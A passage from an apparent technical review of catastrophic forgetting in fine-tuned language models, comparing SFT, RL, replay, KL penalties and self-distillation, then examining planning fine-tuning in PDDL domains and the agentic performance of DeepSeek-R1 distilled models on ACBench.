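RL samples B five times as often as C and rewards both, so it doesn't push the model to abandon B, whereas SFT on solutions that all happen to use C does. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that RL with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest perfect solution if each update fits the reweighted answers almost exactly and the set of possible models has a geometry that neural networks generally lack. With small gradient steps in this three-answer example, B would grow faster than C because the model samples it more often, and RL would end somewhere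 between 1.20 and 1.39.

The theorem and this example use KL(new ‖ old), but the best predictor of forgetting was KL(old ‖ new). KL(old ‖ new) is infinite for all three new models because each gives zero probability to at least one answer that had nonzero probability under the old model. Real models never give an answer exactly zero probability. If each zero were 0.01 instead, KL(old ‖ new) would be 2.62 for the proportional solution and 3.63 for C alone, so the proportional solution would still have the smaller divergence.

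### Which part of RL protects old abilities

RL differs from SFT in three main ways. It trains on answers the model currently generates, it often includes a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model, and methods such as GRPO weight each answer by an advantage estimate, which compares its score with those of other answers to the same prompt. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested these differences one at a time in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

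They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They averaged the losses in performance on the other tasks, on harder mathematics and on two safety tests. The SFT examples came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the gain on the trained task followed by the average loss elsewhere, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

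| Model | Trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

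Chen and colleagues tested REINFORCE, an older RL method, without an advantage estimate. On most tasks, models trained with it forgot about as little as those trained with GRPO. This could be because they also learned less, but that doesn't explain the Qwen results on Countdown, where REINFORCE produced a slightly larger gain than SFT and no loss on other tasks, while SFT caused a 29.2-point loss. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference to forgetting, except for the Llama models on IFEval.

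The most likely reason models forget less under RL is therefore that they train on their own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion by testing whether RL benefits from training on wrong answers too. They trained one model only on its own correct answers, and it retained old abilities about as well as a model trained with GRPO. A model trained with SimPO, which uses right and wrong answers written by other models, forgot about as much as one trained with SFT.

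The answers also have to be recent. Chen and colleagues tried SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began, and the model still forgot a great deal. With MMLU as the new task, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks, compared with 0.5 under GRPO. This seems to conflict with the simple account in the worked example, where keeping the starting model's correct answers gives the closest possible solution. A plausible reason is that the training set had at most five answers per prompt, so two passes over it taught the model to reproduce those particular texts as well as the general proportions.

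SFT on fresh answers generated at the start of each pass through the training data matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with mild or no forgetting. It takes less compute than RL, which needs new answers at every step. SFT on answers collected during an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than RL.

To see why this might happen, Chen and colleagues simulated a model as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT minimises KL(ideal ‖ model) and RL minimises KL(model ‖ ideal), where the ideal model has both the old and new abilities. SFT moved probability away from the old curve to cover the new target, and the model lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old knowledge. RL moved the second curve onto the target and left the first almost unchanged. When the model was a single curve, RL caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. RL also began to cause forgetting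 when the target was far away, so its advantage may shrink when a task requires something quite unlike anything the model already does.

Neither study establishes how much of the SFT loss was permanent. After SFT on the Countdown puzzle, the two larger models' win rates in a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to 0.0% and from 36.5% to 0.4%. After RL, they were 42.0% and 34.6%. Drops this large may mean that the models learned to answer everything in the puzzle's format but kept the underlying knowledge.

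### Where KL divergence fails as a predictor

Chen and colleagues also tested the proposed link between KL and forgetting, measuring KL in the same direction as Shenfeld and colleagues, and found a correlation of only 0.52. GRPO had both the smallest KL and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. Between the two kinds of SFT, though, the one with the smaller KL caused more forgetting in four of the six. KL values also aren't comparable between tasks. GRPO training on Countdown produced a KL of 70.6 in the small Llama model without any loss elsewhere, while the 14.0-point loss in the small Qwen model came with a KL of only 3.0.

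One reason may be that a model can change a lot on the new task and little on others, or the reverse. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, trained five Qwen base models on mathematics and measured how much their predictions changed on mathematics and on seven other tasks. Their measure was Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that compares both distributions with their average. RL changed the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's predictions by 0.0406 nats on mathematics and 0.0034 on the other tasks, where its scores rose by 0.2 points. Training the same model to imitate Qwen3-8B changed its predictions by 0.0061 nats on mathematics and 0.0100 on the other tasks, and lowered its scores on those tasks by 2.7 points. Judging by the change on mathematics alone, one would have wrongly expected RL to cause more forgetting.

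Across methods, change outside mathematics tracked forgetting more consistently than change within mathematics. But change outside mathematics is a less convenient warning sign, because developers have to decide in advance which other abilities to check.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for an explanation inside the network. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and searched for its chemistry "circuit", the attention heads that determine its answers to chemistry questions. They replaced a head's activity with its activity on an altered question, such as one about a different molecule, and looked for the smallest set of heads for which this changed the answer to match the altered question.

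The original circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads. After SFT, the new circuit contained 52% of the original heads, and after RL it contained 68%. Random sets of the same sizes would have contained 46% and 51%, so the SFT circuit overlapped with the original only slightly more than expected by chance. The RL model also retained more of its old abilities, even though its outputs had moved further from the starting model's, as measured by KL(starting ‖ tuned).

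This is further evidence that output KL alone does not fully predict forgetting, but it does not directly contradict *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task, whereas Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old ones. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also started RL from the SFT model, so they tested RL after SFT, and they studied only one model. The circuit they traced was for chemistry, the new subject, so it is unclear whether circuits for the forgotten skills changed in the same way.

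### Replaying old data and penalising drift

Developers who have good written examples may not want to switch to RL. One option is to keep SFT and replay old data alongside the new examples. Most companies do not publish the data behind their models, so Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used ordinary web pages as a substitute. They combined this with a KL penalty:

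L = L_SFT + β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The tuned model π is the first argument of the KL divergence, and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps π close to the starting model π₀. For small changes in the weights, the penalty behaves much like elastic weight consolidation, except that each weight's importance is measured on the new prompts instead of the old task.

Researchers tested four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five writing tasks, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, with 1,000 training examples per task. They trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that amounted to less than 0.5% of each model. Plain SFT with these adapters lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by 15.4 points, although many developers expect adapters to limit forgetting.

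The table gives forgetting followed by the improvement on the new task, averaged over the four models. The improvement is in points of BERTScore, which measures how closely a text matches a reference answer.

| Penalty β | No replay | One web text per new example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 / 2.5 | 5.4 / 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 / 2.7 | 2.8 / 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 / 1.8 | −0.1 / 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.7 | −0.2 / 0.4 |

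Replay alone removed about two-thirds of the forgetting with almost no loss in the new skill, though it doubled the amount of training. Using three or seven web texts per example helped only a little more. Combining replay with a weak penalty kept the full improvement and reduced forgetting to 2.8 points. A penalty ten times stronger eliminated forgetting but also removed about 40% of the improvement.

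These writing tasks required only modest changes to the models, which already scored around 81 before training. Learning a new way of reasoning may require larger changes, and the same penalty could then hinder learning more. It is also unclear whether web pages can substitute for the worked solutions that taught a model to reason.

### Self-distillation with a hint

On-policy distillation tries to train on the model's own answers, as RL does, with the detailed feedback of SFT. The student writes an answer, and a teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each step. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given a hint, such as a worked solution. The student learns to answer as if it had been given the hint, and no outside model's style enters the training data.

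*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) offers a mathematical reason why this could prevent forgetting. It models reasoning as a walk through a graph whose points are stages in an argument. Routine steps link points within a cluster, and difficult key steps lead from one cluster to another. A task is solved when the walk reaches the right final cluster. The hint marks only the key steps of a correct route.

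The teacher differs from the student only where the hint applies, so training changes the student's probabilities only at those points. Uemura and Suzuki prove that, under their assumptions, training on later tasks does not reduce the probability of any key step the model has already learned. SFT on a complete solution adjusts every step, including routine steps that an earlier task may need to take differently. In their theoretical model, continued SFT drives the probability of every conflicting old route towards zero. If an old task had ten equally likely routes and six conflicted with the new task, success on the old task would fall to at most 40%.

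Much of this protection follows from their assumption that related tasks never require different key steps at the same point. Conflicts then arise only among routine steps, which self-distillation does not change. But the student also keeps any errors in its routine steps that SFT could have corrected.

Their experiment with Qwen3-1.7B followed the theory closely. They built a graph from the model's solutions to algebra and probability problems, then trained the model on the algebra steps and then the probability steps. Self-distillation preserved the model's algebra, while SFT damaged it. Each hint applied only at a point where the student had gone wrong, and they capped how far it could move the teacher's probabilities. These hints were much more selective than a full worked solution in the teacher's prompt.

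Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, used full solutions and found that the method made reasoning models worse at mathematics, the subject they were training on. All five models they tested lost accuracy on three sets of competition problems. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 37.2% to 30.8% on average, and Qwen3-8B fell from 63.5% to 57.8%. Further experiments with the smallest model traced the damage to the hint:

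| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Larger teacher without the solution | 39.2% |
| Larger teacher with the solution | 35.0% |
| Copy of itself with the solution | 30.8% |

A teacher model that has seen the solution is less uncertain about the next token, so it gives low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which reasoning models use when they start to check their work or try another approach. In Qwen3-4B, the typical share of positions where no next token had a probability of at least 25% fell from 8.3% to 3.5% when the teacher was given the full solution. After training, the students wrote shorter answers, with fewer signs of checking and backtracking even after adjusting for length. They did as well as before training, or better, with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens for reasoning, but did worse with 32,000 or more.

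The 4,096-token limit on answers during training does not seem to explain the shorter reasoning, because the larger teacher without the solution improved the student under the same limit. Giving the teacher only the final answer also did less harm than giving it the full solution, which fits Uemura and Suzuki's emphasis on selective hints. The failure is therefore compatible with their theorem, but it shows that the result depends heavily on a kind of hint that common versions of the method do not use.

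Xu and colleagues tested on-policy distillation with several kinds of teacher. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after training on mathematics.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: maths | Other tasks | Qwen3-8B: maths | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +9.79 | −4.50 | +16.00 | −2.83 |
| RL | +6.48 | +0.23 | +14.07 | +0.75 |
| Distillation from the SFT model | +2.21 | −2.72 | +13.02 | −4.14 |
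| Distillation from the RL model | +6.17 | −0.24 | +14.16 | +0.75 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-14B base | −0.76 | −1.29 | +0.24 | −1.05 |
| Self-distillation with a solution | −0.62 | −0.47 | −3.01 | −0.05 |

Every distilled student learned from its own answers, yet those with SFT-trained teachers still forgot. On-policy data does not guarantee retention, because feedback on that data can pass on the teacher's habits. SFT-trained teachers often opened with words such as "Okay", which the students rarely used. Ignoring the teacher's feedback on only the first token raised the students' mathematics scores by 3.36 points on average. Self-distillation with a solution preserved other abilities in these two models but taught them no mathematics, so it is poor evidence that the method can do both. Xu and colleagues also cite *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), by Meng Wang and colleagues, as earlier evidence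 that retention varies considerably with the teacher.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The few comparisons across sizes show no sign that SFT causes less forgetting in larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their chemistry experiment on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off each time. In Riemer and colleagues' tests, the loss from plain SFT rose with size, from 9.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 20.9 at 14 billion. The largest model ended up slightly worse on the general benchmarks than the smallest had been before training. Part of this increase may come from the learning rate, which Riemer and colleagues chose on the 3-billion-parameter model and used for all four models.

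Settings that protect a small model may be too weak for a larger one. With replay and a weak penalty of 0.001, forgetting was 1.3 points in the smallest model and 5.3 in the largest. With a penalty of 0.01, it stayed close to zero at every size.

The evidence for RL is more limited. Chen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found little forgetting in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Neither study compares SFT with RL on a larger model.

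*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes the one relevant case of replay at 120 billion parameters, the fine-tuning of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super to write Welsh, reflect British culture and work in a computer terminal. About 22% of the training examples came from the original model, and the mixture also included some of its earlier training data. Accuracy on medium-difficulty terminal tasks rose from 43.6% to 52.7%, and accuracy on GSM8K went from 93.6% to 94.0%.

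Drayson did not train a version without replay at that size, so the model might have kept its arithmetic anyway. In trials on a related 4-billion-parameter model, adding replay raised the instruction-following score from 86.1% to 88.2%, close to the original 88.7%. It did not restore the GSM8K score, which was 85.8% originally, 81.7% without replay and 81.1% with it. Other settings also changed between those trials. Because GSM8K is a short test, the larger model's steady score is weak evidence that its longer reasoning survived.

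## Models fine-tuned to write plans

Planning tests long reasoning more strictly than GSM8K does, because one illegal step makes a whole plan invalid and a program can check every step. A small model fine-tuned to write plans solved 82.9% of problems in the ten settings it had trained on and none in two new ones. This apparent damage counts as forgetting only if the model could solve problems in the new settings before fine-tuning.

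### A problem with three blocks

In Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise, a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The state is the set of facts true at a given moment, such as "C is on A" and "the hand is empty". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the hand can perform it, and effects, which change the state.

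Researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the possible actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Here is one of the four Blocksworld actions, followed by the core of the problem file:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
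               (not (ontable ?x)) (not (handempty))))

(:objects a b c)
(:init (on c a) (ontable a) (ontable b)
       (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it. The shortest plan has six actions:

| Action | Blocks afterwards |
|---|---|
| (unstack c a) | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| (put-down c) | All three on the table |
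| (pick-up b) | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| (stack b c) | B on C, A on the table |
| (pick-up a) | B on C, A in the hand |
| (stack a b) | A on B, B on C |

Even this small problem takes some foresight. A planner that put A on B first would have to remove it before moving B onto C. The number of possible arrangements grows quickly, from 13 with three blocks to almost 59 million with ten.

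A plan checker, such as the program VAL, works through a plan from the starting state. It tests each action's preconditions, applies the effects, and finally tests the goal. A plan that began with (pick-up a) would fail immediately because C is on A. A plan that kept picking up B and putting it down again would break no rule, so it would be executable, but it would not be valid because it would never reach the goal of building the tower.

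The domain file contains all the rules, so a general planning program can solve problems in a domain without training on it. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the conventional planner Fast Downward solved all 600 test problems in ordinary Blocksworld and in two versions with the names changed, taking about a quarter of a second on average.

### Ten familiar domains and two new ones

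Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld. They generated 4,000 examples per domain and set aside a fifth of the total for validation. Each example contained a domain file, a problem file and a plan that VAL had accepted. They tested the model on 100 new problems from each training domain and 250 from each of two domains not used in training, Rover and Briefcase.

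After three passes through the data, 82.9% of the model's plans in the familiar domains were valid. The rate was 100% in two domains but 56% in Parking and 16% in Satellite. In Blocksworld, the model scored 96% after the first pass, 50% after the second and 90% after the third, a larger swing than chance would produce on 100 problems.

None of the 250 plans in Rover or the 250 in Briefcase was valid, so the true success rate in each domain is very probably below 1.2%. Yet the plans were correctly written, used the right kinds of object and rarely broke a precondition. They mostly looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model could apply much of the information in a new domain file, but it could not choose actions that would reach the goal.

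### Renamed symbols, compact plans and a plan checker

Belcamino and colleagues trained three variants to find out what the model relied on. For the first, they replaced meaningful names with arbitrary symbols such as a_0 and p_3. The symbols were consistent within each example but changed between examples, so the model could not learn that one symbol always meant "drive". The share of renamed examples rose gradually from none to all during training, and the test problems were renamed too.

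The second variant learned to write plans without time stamps, brackets or an end marker, so "00100: (move truck1 depot1 depot2) END" became "move truck1 depot1 depot2". A program restored the usual format before VAL checked the plans.

The third variant was the compact model trained with one pass of SFT and then RL. A valid plan received a reward of 1, an executable plan that missed the goal received 0.1, and a plan that broke a precondition received −0.1. Unreadable output received 0, which is oddly higher than the reward for a readable plan with one illegal step.

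The table gives the percentage of valid plans in each training domain.

| Domain | Standard | Renamed | Compact | Checker rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 99 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Floor-tile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Child-snack | 91 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| Spanner | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
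| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Miconic | 95 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Average | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |

Belcamino and colleagues concluded from the drops of more than ten points that the model depended heavily on surface form, but the results by domain support a narrower conclusion. Nearly all of the loss from renaming came from Maintenance. Across the other nine domains, the average fell only from 81.2% to 79.3%, so meaningful names mattered little there. The compact format lowered scores in Blocksworld and Floor-tile, while the other eight domains improved slightly on average. Each variant was trained only once, and the standard model's Blocksworld score had changed by 46 points between passes, so instability may explain some of the drop to 4%.

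Other work also casts doubt on the idea that language models generally depend on meaningful names to plan. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had language models write Python programs that could solve any problem in a domain. The models sometimes did better when meaningless symbols replaced the names, for example with (p2 o1 o3) in place of (at dog kitchen).

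RL with checker rewards quickly raised the model's score in the ten training domains, from 51.9% to 80.1% after half a pass, although a full pass of RL took about five times as long as one of SFT. RL also largely fixed the compact model's failure in Blocksworld. But the rewards came only from the training domains, and the model still scored 0% in Rover and Briefcase, as did the other two variants.

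### Falling back on familiar actions

An earlier experiment also found that a fine-tuned model can write plans that are executable but don't reach the goal. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct on eight domains described in ordinary English. The model produced valid plans for about 99% of new problems of familiar length, but for only 34.8% of longer ones, which needed 17 to 32 actions. In two new domains, none of its plans was valid, though 35% were executable in Hanoi and 1% in Storage.

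The researchers also tested the model on a version of Blocksworld with misleading names, in which "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The model still wrote the ordinary Blocksworld actions, even when the researchers supplied the first step. Blocksworld was a training domain, so this result doesn't explain the failures in Hanoi and Storage. It fits the proposal by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan that fine-tuning skews a model's inference about which task a prompt sets.

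Training the model to write out each action's preconditions and effects, with the problem's sentences shuffled, made every plan in the two new domains executable. But none was valid, because none reached the goal.

RL raised the share of valid plans in the new domains from zero to 12.5%, which Huang and colleagues interpreted as a more general planning strategy. But the model without RL already solved 12.2% of these problems when it had three attempts at each, and further attempts did not help the RL model. RL may simply have made the model produce on its first attempt plans that it could already produce within three. A score of 0% from one attempt per problem can therefore hide some ability, and Belcamino and colleagues allowed only one attempt.

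### Knowing the rules without using them

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) searched inside the network for the rules of the planning domains. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B separately on Blocksworld with three to five blocks and on a simplified delivery domain called Logistics. The training plans were efficient solutions from a conventional planner, random sequences of legal actions, or random sequences that never returned to an earlier state. Each random sequence's final state served as its goal. All these models solved 97% to 100% of new problems of the same size.

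The researchers stopped each model partway through a plan and listed every possible next action, legal or not. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's activations to distinguish legal actions from illegal ones. The probes did this almost perfectly but were less accurate at identifying the state. In Blocksworld, they always detected whether the hand was empty but often failed to identify which block was on which. Emami and colleagues therefore describe the recovery of the rules as partial. The probe results also show only that the information is present in the activations, as the researchers did not test whether the model used it to choose actions.

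The probabilities that the models gave to actions led to a different conclusion. The table shows, as percentages, how often a Blocksworld model ranked every legal action above every illegal one, and how often it reached the goal when the researchers added more blocks.

| Training plans | Legal actions ranked first | Goal reached, 6 blocks | 8 blocks | 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
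| Random, no repeated states | 36 | 53 | 6 | 0 |
| Efficient solutions | 9 | 59 | 14 | 6 |

The model that was best at ranking legal actions never reached a goal with six or more blocks, although 72% of its six-block plans contained only legal actions. A model trained on random plans learns that any legal action may come next, while one trained on efficient solutions learns to prefer one good action and gives the other legal actions almost as low a probability as illegal ones. The score of 9% therefore does not mean that the model lacked the rules, since the probes could still find them. The gap between 53% and 59% is too small to interpret, because results for efficient solutions varied by 27 points between training runs.

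### Failing to transfer is not forgetting

A model's failure in Rover after training counts as forgetting only if the model could plan there before. Otherwise, it failed to transfer what it learned in other domains. Telling the two apart requires a score from before training, which Belcamino and colleagues do not report for either new domain. They mention that RL on the untuned model produced extremely sparse rewards, so it must rarely have written a valid plan even in the training domains. It therefore probably could not plan in Rover or Briefcase either, though this evidence is indirect.

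Li, Chen and Varakantham (2024), in *Unlocking Large Language Model's Planning Capabilities with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning*, trained models on 200 Blocksworld problems or 400 Logistics problems and tested each model on both domains. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Test domain | Untuned | Trained on the other domain | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
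| GPT-3.5 | Blocksworld | 3.7 | 3.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Logistics | 0.7 | 0.3 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3, 8B | Blocksworld | 0 | 0.3 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3, 8B | Logistics | 0 | 0 | 44.4 |

Li and colleagues describe the models trained on the other domain as even worse than untuned ones, but the differences are too small to support that. In Logistics, GPT-3.5 gave two correct answers out of 300 before fine-tuning and one after. The untuned models had almost no planning ability to forget, and only they had a worked example in their prompts.

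Learning both domains didn't seem to strain the network's capacity either. After training on 400 examples from each, Llama solved 79.6% of the Blocksworld problems and 54.0% of the Logistics problems, compared with 67.6% and 45.4% after training on each domain alone. Mixed training did better in ten of the 14 comparisons.

Low scores before training can also understate a model's planning ability. In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on four planning domains with added safety rules. The untuned models scored 0%, mostly because they wrote plans in the wrong format or named actions and objects that did not exist. After SFT they scored 59% to 67%. The researchers also switched off the Qwen3 models' chain of thought, which may have hidden some planning ability. A fair test for forgetting would let the untuned model reason at length, show it the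 required format and give it several attempts.

Stronger models would have more planning skill to lose. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without planning-specific training or outside help, averaged about 97% on four tasks from the benchmark PlanBench, including a renamed version of Blocksworld. Fine-tuning such a model on a few domains and retesting it on the rest would show whether it can forget how to plan.

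The 0% result also does not show whether training on plans damaged the model's reasoning outside planning. Belcamino and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues did not test this. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) came closest in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B to translate planning problems into PDDL, then tested it on ProntoQA, a set of logic questions, where it scored 90%. But they compared it with GPT-4o, which scored 66%, and not with the same Qwen model before training, so the comparison does not show whether training helped or hurt its logical reasoning. There is reason to suspect some loss after SFT, because SFT on the Countdown puzzle damaged other abilities in *Retaining by Doing*.

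## What DeepSeek-R1's distilled models gained and lost

In one test of PDDL planning, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 made 1% progress towards its goals on average, while a general Qwen model of the same size made 33%. The distilled model was unusually good at mathematics for its size, so distillation seems to have improved its mathematics at the expense of its planning. As with the models fine-tuned to write plans, that conclusion depends on what the model could do before training, and the two models had different training histories.

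### How DeepSeek trained the students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing Qwen and Llama models on 804,745 examples, passing over the data two or three times. The models learned from the text of the teacher's answers, without its output probabilities. DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning, although it thought adding reinforcement learning could improve the models substantially.

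About 600,000 of the examples showed reasoning. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It also discarded chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 or so examples came largely from the data pipeline of DeepSeek-V3, the company's general model, so "R1 answers" is a slightly loose name for the whole set. These examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and some software engineering.

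Mathematics and code made up most of the set. General examples were 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens, because they were short. Most examples were single exchanges, and DeepSeek warned that this might limit R1 in longer conversations.

The table gives each student's starting model and the percentage of problems it solved on a single attempt.

| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
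|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 39.6 |
| Llama, 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 57.5 |

Even the smallest student beat OpenAI's general model GPT-4o at mathematics, where GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME 2024 and 74.6% on MATH-500. DeepSeek did not give scores for the starting models. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) reports 60.6% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the smallest student's starting model. This suggests that the student gained about 23 points, although the two teams may have tested differently.

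DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL alone for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model, which started from the same base and was trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

### What ACBench tested

Dong and colleagues built ACBench, the Agent Compression Benchmark, to find out whether compressed models can still carry out tasks in several steps with the help of tools. It combines existing tests in four areas:

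| Area | Tests | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | T-Eval | Plan, choose and call software tools, then review the results |
| Workflows | WorfBench | Break a task into a graph of connected steps |
| Long texts | LongBench, LongGenBench, Needle-in-the-Haystack | Find information in long texts, or write long answers |
| Applied tasks | AgentBoard | Play text games, solve PDDL problems, run simulated science experiments and use tools over many turns |

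The workflow score, F1, rises when a model includes more of the correct steps and falls when it adds wrong ones. AgentBoard measures both success and progress, so a model gets some credit for reaching part of a goal.

The 15 models were five general Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, InternLM2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, four other small models, and the three smallest R1 students. Dong and colleagues quantized models with GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant. They also removed half the weights using magnitude pruning, Wanda or SparseGPT. With each method, the pruning either followed no fixed pattern or removed two weights in every block of four. They did not retrain the compressed models. The main comparisons included the R1 students without further compression.

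### Distillation beside quantization and pruning

The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B with the 7-billion-parameter R1 student. All figures are percentages, and the last column averages progress over AgentBoard's five applied tasks, including PDDL.

| Model | Tool use | Workflow F1 | PDDL progress | Applied tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 44 | 33.6 | 26.5 |
| Four bits, GPTQ | 71.0 | 44 | 22.9 | 24.0 |
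| Four bits, AWQ | 70.1 | 46 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
| Half pruned, Wanda, any position | 62.3 | 46 | 14.0 | 18.8 |
| Half pruned, Wanda, two in four | 53.1 | 46 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Half pruned, magnitude, two in four | 3.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R1 student, 7B | 43.6 | 20 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

The distilled model scored far below the four-bit models on every test. Its tool-use score was close to the 44.6% that Qwen2.5-7B reached after SparseGPT removed two of every four weights.

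Dong and colleagues report that four-bit storage lowers performance overall by 1% to 3% on workflows and tool use and by 10% to 15% on applied tasks, but these scores don't all fit those ranges. AWQ left average progress on applied tasks unchanged, because a fall from 26.8% to 17.3% in the science simulator offset a rise from 8.2% to 19.7% in text games. There were only 20 games, so some of this change is probably noise. On workflows, GPTQ nearly halved the F1 of Qwen2.5-14B, from 69% to 36%, despite the small average loss.

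The damage from pruning depended heavily on the method and on where weights were set to zero. Removing the smallest weights ruined Qwen2.5-7B's performance, while pruning with Wanda preserved its workflow score. The applied tasks showed damage that the workflow test did not, especially when two of every four consecutive weights had to be zero.

### Several differences in one comparison

The 7-billion-parameter student began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, so comparing it with the general Qwen2.5-7B combines the effects of mathematical specialisation and distillation. Specialisation alone can do harm. In Harmon and colleagues' counts, continued pretraining on mathematics made a Qwen model lose about twice as many answers as it gained. ACBench did not include Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so its results cannot show how much of the gap existed before distillation.

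Instruction tuning may be another difference. DeepSeek started only its largest student from a model labelled as instruction-tuned. Qwen2.5-7B scored 95% on one form of T-Eval's instruction task, which suggests that Dong and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version. If so, the general model had been trained to follow instructions in ways that the student's starting model had not.

Mathematical specialisation is unlikely to explain all the low scores, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama student also scored low and its starting model had no extra training in mathematics. The student scored 27.3% on tool use and 28% on workflows, and it made no progress on the PDDL problems. But ACBench has no tool-use or PDDL result for the original Llama model, so these scores do not establish a loss either.

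Dong and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that R1 had little training in using tools and acting over many turns, so it could not pass those skills on. The makeup of DeepSeek's training set fits this explanation. The second is that a small model has limited capacity, and learning to reason crowds out practical skills. The workflow results fit this less well, because the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 43%, more than twice the 7-billion-parameter student's score.

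### Signs of unreadable answers

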